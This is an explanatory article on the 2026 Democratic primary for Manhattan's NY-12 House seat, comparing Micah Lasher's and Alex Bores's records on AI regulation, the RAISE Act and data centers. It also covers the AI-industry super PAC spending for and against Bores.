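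Even so, his gift was almost five times what Lasher's own campaign had raised by the end of March. It was about a quarter of the outside spending in the race, which *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) puts at more than $39 million. Most of the rest came from groups with a stake in AI policy. Outside groups also spent about $2 million against Lasher.

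Lasher was uncomfortable with this kind of money, at least in principle. He had introduced a bill to end corporate spending in New York campaigns, and he refused contributions from corporate PACs. But his campaign website had a page, *Media*, that set out the message he wanted voters to hear. Campaigns often post such pages so that friendly groups can pick up their themes without private contact, which could count as coordination. Lasher's campaign explained on the page that it existed because super PACs were "an unfortunate reality," and that Lasher believed "pages like this shouldn't exist."

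Super PACs also supported Bores, though he objected to them. He told the Jim Owles club that he took PAC money only from labor unions and would gladly sign a pledge to keep all super PACs out of the race, including those supporting him.

### What the candidates raised themselves

Lasher's committee, Lasher for Congress (2026), reported raising $702,310 in the third quarter of 2025, although he had opened it less than four weeks before the quarter ended. He raised another $672,450 in the fourth quarter and about $697,000 in the first three months of 2026.

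At the end of 2025, Bores had $2.2 million to Lasher's $1.4 million. City & State (2026) reported that few of Bores's donations came from the district. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, replied that he had raised the second-highest amount of any candidate from donors in Manhattan and NY-12. Both can be true, since a small share of the largest total may still be a lot of money. Bores and Lasher raised roughly equal amounts in the first quarter of 2026.

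The Campaign Finance Dashboard gives these totals through March 31, 2026:

| Candidate | Raised | Spent | Cash on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Conway | $3,233,721 | $2,115,099 | $1,118,622 |
| Alex Bores | $2,873,154 | $490,474 | $2,382,681 |
| Jack Schlossberg | $2,295,141 | $1,280,291 | $1,014,850 |
| Micah Lasher | $2,071,992 | $480,800 | $1,591,192 |

Lasher had raised the least of the four, but with twelve weeks to go he had the second most money left, behind Bores, because Conway and Schlossberg had already spent more than half of theirs. Bloomberg's super PAC had been advertising for Lasher since March, so he could save more of his own money for the end.

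### Lasher's platform

Lasher set out his plan for confronting Trump in a 65-page document called "Project 2026." The first part described how Democrats could slow Republicans down while still in the minority, including through discharge petitions, which let a majority of House members force a vote on a bill that the leadership is holding back. The second part listed investigations that a Democratic House should open, and the third listed laws to rewrite so that a later president could not repeat what Trump had done. Lasher was also willing to let the government shut down rather than vote to fund what he called Trump's "fascist policies."

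Lasher supported impeaching Trump but did not expect the Senate to remove him. Conviction takes two thirds of the Senate, and Lasher told Walsh that Conway and Schlossberg misunderstood the Republican Party if they were counting on 17 of its senators to convict. He thought the House should impeach anyway, because not doing so would make the power meaningless. Schlossberg was more hopeful. At an April forum covered in Our Town Downtown's *NY-12 Candidates Take on Key Issues, Trump in Panel at 92NY* (2026), he called it a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to remove the president.

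Lasher wanted to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. In January 2026, the day after a federal officer in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, Lasher flew there and spent two days joining protests and meeting legislators. In *Candidate Answers to JOLDC*, he said that until Congress agreed to close the agency, he would withhold money from the Department of Homeland Security unless agents were required to carry judicial warrants, show identification and stay out of places such as schools and hospitals. He had already written two state bills on the subject, and Hochul had taken up both in her budget. One restricted warrantless arrests in sensitive places, and the other let New Yorkers sue individual ICE agents in state court.

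Lasher's launch video called for Medicare for All, which would give every American government health insurance, but his platform page supported that "or a similar plan that ensures universal care." The broader wording would let him vote for a system that kept private insurance. He may have chosen it deliberately, since he described himself as practical and Congress was unlikely to pass Medicare for All soon.

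He also pointed to the redistricting amendment he had introduced in Albany as a way to "fight fire with fire."

On housing, Lasher wanted to expand tax credits and rental assistance, and to use federal money to push states and cities to allow more construction. Conway objected at the April forum that Trump would never sign such a bill. Lasher also wanted to repeal the Faircloth Amendment, a federal limit on new public housing.

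He combined some of these ideas into a program for young adults. The federal government would guarantee a first job through paid national service, help with the down payment on a first home or an equivalent cost for renters, and provide paid family leave. Walsh liked the idea but thought it would be "fantastically expensive." To raise revenue, Lasher supported a wealth tax on the richest households and several other tax increases.

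Bores agreed with much of this, including abolishing ICE, impeaching Trump, taxing large fortunes and repealing the Faircloth Amendment. But he attacked Lasher's approach, writing in his questionnaire that the party had plenty of "plans" and "playbooks" but not enough organizers and fighters. He argued that a candidate who had beaten Trump in a legislative fight was better than one who "just" wrote about it. The fight he meant was over the RAISE Act, which became law despite Trump's executive order against state AI rules. Lasher could answer that he had also passed laws in response to Trump, including the one on housing discrimination.

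### Israel and military aid

Israel came up constantly in the race, but the two leading candidates differed little on it. Strauss (2026) reported in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* that Lasher and Bores both said they supported Israel and opposed its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Neither wanted to block weapons sales. In each of the city's other contested House races, at least one of the top two candidates accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and supported conditions on military aid.

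Lasher supported American funding for Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defense system, and opposed conditions on aid that singled out Israel, according to Jewish Insider. That wording did not rule out conditions on every country receiving American weapons. Lasher and Bores both told the Jim Owles club that they would have voted against the House's censure of Rashida Tlaib, a Palestinian American congresswoman, over her remarks about Israel. Bores called the motion "Republican grandstanding." Lasher thought it threatened free speech but strongly condemned her remarks.

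The two candidates differed more in whom they appealed to. Lasher told a Jewish community forum in May that he had spent 44 years as "a proud Zionist Jew" and hoped for another 44. Bores's coalition included both pro-Israel moderates and progressive groups critical of Israel, and Strauss said Bores's promise to be tough on AI companies held it together. A voter who wanted military aid to end had no obvious reason to prefer either man on that issue.

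By June, Lasher had grown tired of the subject of Israel. He said he spent a great deal of time wrestling with the "horrors" of what was happening there, but worried that the race's political conversation had become "obsessed" with the country.

### Why Mamdani stayed out

Mayor Mamdani endorsed candidates in the city's three other competitive House primaries but not in NY-12, although he had recently moved into the district. City Council Speaker Julie Menin, who lived near him on the Upper East Side, also stayed neutral.

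Mamdani had some reason to get involved. The New York Times reported that the district had split almost evenly between him and Andrew Cuomo in the 2025 mayoral primary, and most of its likely Democratic voters approved of his work as mayor. Mamdani's endorsement might have decided a close race.

The most likely explanation is that none of the four leading candidates was a natural choice for Mamdani. Walsh described them all as liberals of one kind or another and noted that none was openly courting the left. Lasher and Bores both disagreed with Mamdani about Israel, so endorsing either could have annoyed some of his supporters. He also had little reason to make an enemy of either. Lasher had supported Stringer in the mayoral primary and Bores had supported State Senator Zellnor Myrie, but both backed Mamdani in the general election.

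When Lasher endorsed Mamdani in 2025, he wrote a long social media post describing his "deeply felt disagreements" with him, including over Israel's status as a Jewish state, and promising both to help him and to hold him to account. The two had served together in the Assembly and remained on good terms. Hoylman-Sigal said on election night that Lasher would be a bridge between the mayor and the Jewish community. An endorsement from Mamdani might have made that role harder, since many of the Jewish voters Lasher needed distrusted the mayor.

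## Lasher's record and positions on AI before the vote

Lasher co-sponsored New York's AI safety law and several narrower AI bills, but most of his work in the Assembly was on other subjects. In April 2026 his campaign's platform page had twelve sections, on topics from housing costs to foreign policy, and none was about AI. By June he was telling voters that his record on regulating AI was better than Bores's.

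### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Bores sponsored it in the Assembly as bill A6453, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Senate version. The bill that the Legislature passed applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025). Very few companies spend that much. A start-up that built an app on another company's model would have had no new duties.

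A company above the threshold had to publish a safety plan and its risk evaluations. The plan had to cover severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or commits crimes automatically. If someone stole a dangerous model, or a model began to behave dangerously, the company had 72 hours to report it to the state attorney general. The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that risked catastrophe, which Tech Brew (2025) summarized as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for violations.

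Gounardes pointed out that many large AI companies had already promised to write safety plans. But no law required them to keep that promise, so a company under pressure from competitors could drop its plan. Jack Schlossberg criticized Bores's regulation at a June debate, calling it "a dream come true" for tech companies because it gave them too much control, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*. Each company would write its own plan under the law, but without the law it didn't have to have one at all.

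Both houses passed the bill in June 2025, the Senate on June 12. City & State (2025) called it fairly significant and noted the "intense, last-minute lobbying" against it by tech companies with billionaire backers. The lobbying continued into the fall because Hochul had until about the end of the year to sign or veto the bill.

In December Hochul proposed a rewrite of the bill. Fox News reported that her version dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk," gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and weakened the penalties. It reportedly copied much of a California law that the big AI companies found more acceptable. Julie Samuels of TechNYC, which represents the city's tech industry, thought that was sensible, since matching laws in two large states would amount to a national standard. Gounardes accused those who wanted a weaker bill of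 caving to "Big Tech and VC bullies." Bores believed the groups then spending to defeat him also wanted to frighten the governor.

Hochul's proposal was a bargaining position, and the sponsors won back some of what she had cut before she signed the act later that month. In a May interview with a panel of journalists, New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), Bores said that the final law was weaker than the bill the Legislature had passed, which was weaker than his earlier drafts. He still called it "the strongest AI safety law in the country" and said he was embarrassed for the country that this was so. By his account, it requires more detail than California's law about companies' safety plans, testing and incidents. It also creates a state agency to gather data and recommend further rules.

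Lasher had a small part in A6453. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* page lists him as a co-sponsor, which means he publicly supported the bill but did not necessarily help write or negotiate it. He presumably voted for it as well. He supported the stronger version of the bill, before Hochul cut it back.

### Lasher's claim to the better voting record

Lasher had little AI legislation of his own. The Assembly lists him as lead sponsor of 40 bills from roughly his first year, and only one clearly concerns AI: A793, on self-driving taxis in New York City. This is probably because he "shied away from topics that were already well-covered by colleagues," as he wrote in *A view from the assembly chamber*. AI was one of those topics. Bores had introduced more than half a dozen bills on it by March 2025, according to City & State (2025).

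Lasher did not concede the issue of AI to Bores. In a televised debate, he told Bores, "I will stack our records against each other any day of the week," Goldiner reports in *NY's 12th District candidates Lasher, Bores and Schlossberg spar over AI*. Bores replied that he had been "leading the fight in regulating this technology."

Lasher was more specific at a fundraiser in June, where he told a guest who asked for his position on AI that he was the one candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence." The host, an economist, described the evening in Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*. Citing Politico, the article said that Bores had often been the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's AI legislation, such as bills to study AI's effect on state jobs, limit banks' use of AI in lending, restrict its use in hiring, and protect health data.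 Bores had objected mostly that the bills were too broad.

The host was raising money for Lasher, and the article is predictably friendly to him. The host allowed that Bores might have a legitimate concern, since well-meant laws are often badly drafted, but doubted that "Lasher's legislation" had such flaws, given Lasher's many years in government. This argument is flawed because other members wrote the bills that fit the four descriptions, and Lasher was at most a co-sponsor.

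**Bank lending.** Lasher was the only co-sponsor of A773, according to the New York State Assembly's *A00773 Summary*. The bill would regulate the software banks use to decide whom to lend to, and would let loan applicants opt out of its use. Its sponsor was Linda Rosenthal, who had endorsed Lasher.

Rosenthal narrowed the bill over successive versions, published in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A773C* (2025). The original covered any tool that "substantially" assisted a lending decision, so it could have applied to a score that a loan officer merely consulted. Later versions cover only software that materially automates or replaces a human decision. The original also described an independent audit to test whether a tool tended to harm applicants of a particular race or sex. Lasher's housing law is based on a similar idea and also does not require proof of intent.

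The bill became eligible for a full Assembly vote on April 30, 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to the use of automated lending decision-making tools by banks*. LegiScan's *NY S08115* records that the Senate Banks Committee approved the companion bill 5 to 2 on May 12. The Assembly does not appear to have held a final vote before the primary.

Lasher co-sponsored A3779, George Alvarez's bill to stop employers from screening job candidates or workers with an automated tool, or with electronic monitoring, unless the tool had gone through an impact assessment in the past year. Employers would also have to tell candidates they were using one, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A03779* (2025). New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, so the bill would have mattered most to employers elsewhere in the state. It got as far as the Rules Committee in June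 2025, as Plural Policy's *A 3779* (2025) shows, but by January 2026 it was back in the Codes Committee.

If neither the lending bill nor the hiring bill reached the Assembly floor, Bores must have voted against them in committee. Lasher could then have voted on them only if he sat on the same committees. His name on the bills is better evidence that he supported them than any claim about how he voted.

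**Jobs.** Two bills could be the one about AI and state jobs. A4550 would have the state labor department study how AI affects the state workforce over the long term. According to Plural Policy's *A 4550* (2025), it would also forbid any state entity to use AI in a way that displaced a current worker, even if the worker lost only some non-overtime hours. Lasher is not among the co-sponsors on the Assembly's list, though a legislator could easily want the study and think the ban went too far.

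The other possible bill is A9581, the AI Labor Information Act, which Harry Bronson introduced in January 2026. The bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), would require every publicly traded company doing business in the state, and every other business with more than 50 employees, to report once a year on how AI had affected its hiring. Each business would estimate how many workers it had displaced because of AI, how many it had hired, and how many jobs it had decided not to fill. A business that failed to report could be fined up to $500 a day, though it would have 90 days to fix the problem. Bronson is the only sponsor named in the text.

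The Legislature passed A9581 in June, and it was still waiting for Hochul's decision in late July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related* (2026). Its critics made an argument similar to the one attributed to Bores. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought the reports would be inconsistent because employers often couldn't tell whether AI had caused a job loss. Most AI tools, he argued, make workers more productive rather than replace them outright. But Michelle Hinchey, the Senate sponsor, thought legislators needed data before they could decide what to do.

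**Health data.** Rosenthal also sponsored the New York Health Information Privacy Act, which would give people more control over their electronic health data and make it harder to prosecute people for providing or seeking abortions and gender-affirming care. The act would affect AI only indirectly. Hochul vetoed an earlier version in December 2025. That version would have applied to the data of anyone physically present in New York and made businesses wait at least 24 hours before asking a customer for consent. The sponsors removed language that business groups had long opposed and tried again, as Bloomberg Government's *NY Democrats Push New Health Data Privacy Bill After Hochul Veto* (2026) reported.

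The new version, A10357, passed the Senate by 48 to 13 and the Assembly by 96 to 45 in June 2026, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored a separate bill, A2613, which would let patients restrict who sees their health information.

Hochul had rejected the first health data bill as unworkable, and Rosenthal had tightened her own lending bill, so Bores's complaint about breadth had some support. This does not prove he was right in each case, and being the only Democrat to vote no would still set him apart from colleagues who had little sympathy for the tech industry.

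Bores's own AI bills were much more extensive than Lasher's. Besides the RAISE Act, he was the lead sponsor of A768, the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, which is meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating. He told the New York Editorial Board that he had passed two bills on AI in political advertising. He also co-sponsored A8884, which would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems and let people sue over violations, according to LegiPlex's *Alex Bores Authored & Sponsored Legislation*. That right to sue and the bill's provisions on discrimination by AI are hard to reconcile with the Dollars & Sense article's suggestion that Bores was a kind of libertarian who wanted to regulate frontier AI but leave everyday uses such as mortgage lending alone.

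Three more of his bills passed in the weeks before the primary. One restricted chatbots for children, and another required AI developers to disclose information about their training data, as City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* reported. The third, the Stop Deepfakes Act, passed the Assembly 141 to 0.

Lasher's claim that he supported AI bills more consistently than Bores did may well have been narrowly true. But it was misleading about which of them had done more to regulate AI, because Lasher had been in the Assembly for only a year and a half and had mostly added his name to other members' work on the subject.

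Lasher also claimed at the fundraiser that he had "consistently stood up to big tech for over a decade." This claim was even weaker, because he had spent about three years of that decade at Sidewalk Labs, Google's sister company.

### New York's data center moratorium

Lasher supported a moratorium on building data centers, the large computing facilities used to train and run AI models, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. This was probably his clearest disagreement with Bores on AI policy.

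In June 2026, shortly before the primary, the Legislature approved a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of more than 20 megawatts. The bill, by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would also create separate electricity and water rates and require public hearings before the state granted permits again. New York had not yet had a data center boom, but companies including Google supported projects there. The state's grid operator had warned that a surge in requests for power could make the system less reliable, according to *Big Tech takes a drubbing in Albany* (2026). Tech companies opposed the moratorium, and so did unions whose members would have built the facilities, which complicated the choice for Democrats.

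Hochul did not sign Gonzalez's bill that summer. In July she instead issued an executive order imposing the country's first statewide moratorium. According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, the order was narrower than the bill. It applied only to projects above 50 megawatts, so those between 20 and 50 could go ahead, and it lacked the bill's new rates and hearings. Her staff said that an order was the fastest way to act and that the bill raised complicated questions that needed more negotiation. Gonzalez supported the order but on October 13 was still pressing Hochul to sign the bill, in *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026).

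It is less clear whether Lasher would support a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a nationwide pause that would end only after Congress passed a sweeping AI safety law. Someone could support a one-year delay in New York and still think that proposal went much too far.

Bores wanted to allow data centers on strict terms. He told the New York Editorial Board that the grid was badly out of date and that taxpayers or utility customers usually paid to upgrade it, while AI companies had almost unlimited money and would pay a lot to build quickly. He proposed a federal system that would move a company to the front of the line for permits and grid connections if it ran on a very high share of renewable energy, covered the grid upgrades its own project required, and paid a premium toward improving the rest of the grid.

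He thought this had to happen at the federal level because companies could otherwise play states off against one another. He admitted that it was "a narrow path," but thought that not trying would be a mistake for the climate. The plan depends on companies being willing to pay for speed and on the government holding them to the terms. A moratorium is much simpler to enforce, but it would delay the investment that Bores hoped would pay for the grid.

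### Bores's plan for Congress

Bores published a 43-point AI plan in February 2026 and later added a proposal for an "AI dividend." Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* noted that Congress had tried and failed for more than a decade to pass one item in the plan, a national data privacy law. A new member would have had no realistic chance of enacting most of the plan soon, but it showed voters what he would work on.

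Lasher and Bores had both supported the RAISE Act, which addressed the safety of the most powerful models. Bores wanted Congress to go further and require independent safety tests, so that the public would not have to rely on a company's own evaluations. He also proposed mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents and common standards with allied countries to prevent an arms race. He would not give the New York Editorial Board his own estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, but he thought 10 percent was reasonable, which he described as the median answer among AI researchers. He thought any risk measured in whole percentage points called for federal action.

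His proposals for children included age checks, parental consent and safety rules for chatbots, as well as a ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In Albany, he and Gonzalez had already sponsored a bill to bar companies from offering minors chatbots that simulate emotions to create a false sense of companionship, conduct therapy without supervision or encourage self-harm. That bill and the data center bill were still awaiting Hochul's signature in October.

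Bores also wanted to require companies to report how AI was changing their workforces, offer tax incentives for retraining, and tax large AI companies to pay for the dividend. The reporting requirement resembles the AI Labor Information Act, so even if Bores did vote against a bill to study AI and jobs, as Lasher charged, he evidently didn't object to collecting the information. Lasher's own jobs proposal was a federal guarantee of a first job for young adults. It might help people who couldn't find entry-level work because of AI, but he offered it as a way to make life more affordable in general.

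Lasher had introduced his own bill on only one AI subject, self-driving taxis. Bores thought the taxis would eventually come to New York and that companies should keep testing them, but that the cars weren't ready for wide use there. He had once been stuck in one in Los Angeles for at least ten minutes after light rain stopped the city's whole fleet. He pointed out that the cars would have nowhere to pull over in New York. He was also open to requiring, for a generation, that each car have a taxi medallion, to protect drivers who had put their savings into medallions.

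The largest AI question for anyone going to Congress was whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws like New York's. Trump had already tried to undercut state AI rules with his executive order, and parts of the industry wanted Congress to replace them with a single national standard. Bores agreed that most AI regulation should be federal. But he wanted to let states experiment, because they move faster than Congress, and thought they should be free in most cases to adopt stronger rules than the federal ones.

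Lasher's views on preemption have to be inferred from his other positions. He had put his name to a state AI safety law, and his housing law guarded against weaker federal enforcement, so he would probably have opposed any bill that overrode state AI laws while Trump was president. It is harder to guess whether he would have accepted a strong national standard in exchange for giving up some of those laws.

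## AI money, debates and polls in the campaign

In November 2025, Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light national AI rules, chose Bores as its first target. Bores said its donors had pledged $10 million to stop him. Groups that favor AI safety rules backed him, and by primary day they had outspent the network by more than two to one. Lasher attacked Bores over their support in both June debates.

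### Why Leading the Future picked Bores

Investors and technology executives started Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The founders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). They modeled the group on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026).

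Like Fairshake, the network spends in both parties' races, using its affiliates Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Think Big paid for the campaign against Bores. The group had raised $25.03 million by mid-October 2026, including $24.5 million from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), part of a tracker of AI political spending.

The group says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. It opposed Bores's original RAISE Act and accepted the amended version, but continued to call his views extreme, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2026). The training company AI CERTs quoted Josh Vlasto, who helps lead the group, as saying that Bores "just happened to be first."

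Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians, in this case that anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input would become a target. Bores made the same complaint during the race.

Vlasto's "first" suggested that others would follow, but none did. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* (2026) counts 50 races in which the network spent money. The network spent to defeat only Bores and supported candidates in the other 49 races. It spent $8.2 million against him, more than it spent on any other candidate.

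### The attack ads

The ads against Bores began in December 2025. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $1.22 million in spending against him between New Year's Day and the middle of February. Groups file these reports within a day or two of a large purchase, so readers can follow the spending almost week by week.

The best-known ads linked Bores to the ICE contracts of Palantir, where he had worked until 2019. Think Big bought $1.1 million of advertising, AI CERTs reported, and repeated the message in mailers and text messages. Bores said he had quit Palantir because of its immigration work. He responded to the ads with a cease-and-desist letter, which is not legally binding on its own, and Think Big continued to spend against him until the primary.

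Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future, so his money helped fund attacks on Bores for having worked at Palantir.

The ads' focus on ICE made sense in NY-12, where both leading candidates wanted to abolish the agency. An ad that criticized Bores for regulating AI might well have won him votes. NOTUS cited a Pew Research Center poll in which more than half of Americans were "more concerned than excited" about AI. According to AI CERTs, the ads also described his legislation as a threat to innovation and jobs, but that was a harder case to make to Manhattan Democrats.

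Bores's campaign bought its first ads on May 11, almost seven months after he entered the race, according to AIChief, which summarized an article from The Verge. By then he had appeared in a New York magazine cover story. Leading the Future had probably made him better known, although its ads gave voters a reason to dislike him.

### The groups that supported Bores

Most of the money for Bores came through Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helped found it as a counterweight to Leading the Future. The nonprofit has ties to three super PACs: one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. The Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, began supporting Bores in February and had spent nearly $470,000 on him by the end of March, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

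Two smaller super PACs also took part. Dream NYC supported only Bores and had spent $581,549 on him by June 4. It had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

The other was You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen of Ripple, who is also an investor in Anthropic. Larsen told the Associated Press that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation.

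Spending on both sides rose steeply as the vote approached:

| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | AI-linked groups, for Bores | Of which Jobs and Democracy PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.60 million | |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | $3.01 million |
| June 9 | $6.47 million | | $3.90 million |
| Final | $8.16 million | about $19.3 million | $15.03 million |

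The June 9 figures come from the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC each filed the next day. Think Big's figure excludes any December spending.

Until March, the attacks on Bores cost more than three times as much as the ads for him. His supporters had caught up in spending by early June. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $11 million in the last two weeks, nearly three quarters of its total for the race. Much of this money paid for messages to people who could already vote, since early voting began on June 13.

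### How the published totals fit together

Most accounts of the race put the AI money at about $27 million. The Verge's figure, as summarized by the news digest AInauten, was $27.41 million, with $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him.

There is little disagreement about how much was spent against Bores. Transformer's latest count is $8.16 million, which Citation Needed rounds to $8.2 million. Bores gave a higher figure in his concession statement, quoted in WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, saying that a "handful of oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race. That is close to the amount he said they had pledged, but almost $2 million more than Think Big reported.

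The $19 million for Bores includes Larsen's money. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $5.50 million in support of Bores on June 4, and the amounts behind that figure reach it only if the $1.90 million from Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, is included. A primary-day article from The Verge, reposted by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), also counted the super PAC in the $19.4 million total it cited from Transformer.

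Jobs and Democracy PAC accounted for $15.03 million of the final sum, according to Transformer. The remaining $4.2 million, approximately, presumably came from You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, which together had spent $2.48 million by early June.

You Can Push Back's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Larsen had given his super PAC $3,514,412 by the end of May, more than it had spent on Bores. The PAC had put $1,899,600 into independent expenditures and another $1.04 million into operating costs, including $350,000 for a consultant on field work. The operating costs don't count as independent expenditures, even if some of them paid for work that helped Bores.

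You Can Push Back's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that by June 8 the group had also spent $949,259 on a second candidate, Manny Rutinel, who was running for Congress in Colorado. The group had only $579,598 in the bank at the end of May, so it must have raised more money in June or bought some of the ads on credit.

Lower totals for spending in support of Bores mostly come from earlier dates or narrower counts. About a week before the vote, the Associated Press put spending by groups with some Anthropic funding at more than $10 million, counting Larsen separately. Just before the primary, NOTUS reported about $12 million for Public First's network alone.

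Citation Needed's *Public First* (2026) lists $13.2 million in spending on the race, counting only Jobs and Democracy PAC. Transformer's figure for the same committee is $1.8 million higher. Both trackers use federal filings, and Citation Needed's total for the committee's nationwide spending is also lower, so it is probably missing some reports.

The Information reported the highest total, nearly $30 million for and against Bores. It may have rounded up or included groups the others left out.

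### What companies gave and what people gave

The listed donors to the super PACs that bought the ads include executives and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, investors in the two companies, and a nonprofit that received money from Anthropic. Neither company is itself a listed donor, although many headlines described the race as a fight between them.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. It barred the nonprofit from using the money to "influence federal elections," according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. If Public First Action kept to that condition, none of Anthropic's money paid for ads about Bores.

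Public First Action had enough money from other donors to pay for the ads. Carson said it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. By the end of June, it had raised $80 million in total and Anthropic had not given again, Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy PAC about $15.4 million by the end of September.

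The condition matters less than it seems because a group that receives $20 million for its policy work can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action also doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check whose money paid for what. Vlasto called groups like it "dark-money groups," though his own network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, that also keeps its donors secret.

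Anthropic's employees are easier to connect to the ads. Six, including chief executive Dario Amodei, gave Public First's super PACs about $3.15 million. Amodei gave $1 million on May 4, and four others gave a combined $2.1 million between June 8 and June 11, just before the surge in spending on Bores.

Much of this money went to the bipartisan committee, Public First PAC. It raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Since Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about 80 percent of its advertising money on Bores, Amodei and his colleagues almost certainly helped pay for those ads.

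OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the super PAC Leading the Future $12.5 million in September 2025. The gifts were personal, but Citation Needed lists the combined $25 million under OpenAI, which may be why some reports called the super PAC "OpenAI-funded."

Andreessen Horowitz's role as a firm is clearer. The filings list $25 million from each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and both NOTUS and Rogelberg name the firm itself as a backer. Together, the Brockmans and the two investors account for $75 million of the $80.8 million the network raised.

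Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign, under the normal limits on contributions to a candidate. By early June, Transformer had counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic, $73,800 from Google, $57,500 from OpenAI, $23,000 from Microsoft and $16,250 from Meta. These gifts made up roughly a tenth of what his campaign raised. People at OpenAI made 21 contributions to Bores, while the company's president was funding efforts to defeat him.

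No AI-linked group appears to have spent money to elect Lasher. Transformer lists no such spending by Think Big or Jobs and Democracy PAC. Its page on the race includes any candidate who drew AI super PAC spending or donations from AI companies' employees, and in early June it listed only Bores. Rogelberg also wrote that no AI company had spent big money for Lasher, whose outside support came mainly from Bloomberg.

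Lasher benefited from the attacks on his main rival, as did the other candidates. But Leading the Future had little reason to promote him, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First had little reason to fear him. Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." The remark was odd given how much his side was spending on the race, and it weakens the idea that Public First thought AI regulation depended on a Bores victory.

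### The June debates

PIX11 held the first televised debate on Thursday, June 4. It invited only the top four candidates in its poll with Emerson College, so Schwalbe was not invited, according to Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026).

The first question was how the candidates would protect jobs from AI. Lasher turned it against Bores in less than half a minute. He said he was the only candidate on the stage "not backed by any of the big AI companies." Schlossberg then asked whether regulators were "in the pocket of the AI industry."

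The two men then moved on to cryptocurrency, according to City & State New York's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). Lasher brought up Larsen's super PAC and an "A" rating a pro-crypto group had given Bores. He argued that Bores would owe that industry something too.

Bores dismissed the attacks as MAGA talking points and said that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. "They're so feisty today," he said. Conway, who talked mostly about impeaching Trump, later described the scene as a "triangular firing squad." Afterward, Lasher congratulated Bores in front of reporters on "perpetrating a fraud on the voters."

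Lasher was right that the AI companies weren't backing him, and voters could reasonably worry about a regulator whose supporters included Anthropic's chief executive. But Lasher had less evidence that Bores had done the industry any favors. Bores had written the RAISE Act before any of these groups spent money on him, and his plan for Congress would have taxed large AI companies and required independent tests of their models. Anthropic would have had to comply too, though a company that already takes safety precautions may find such rules less burdensome than its competitors do.

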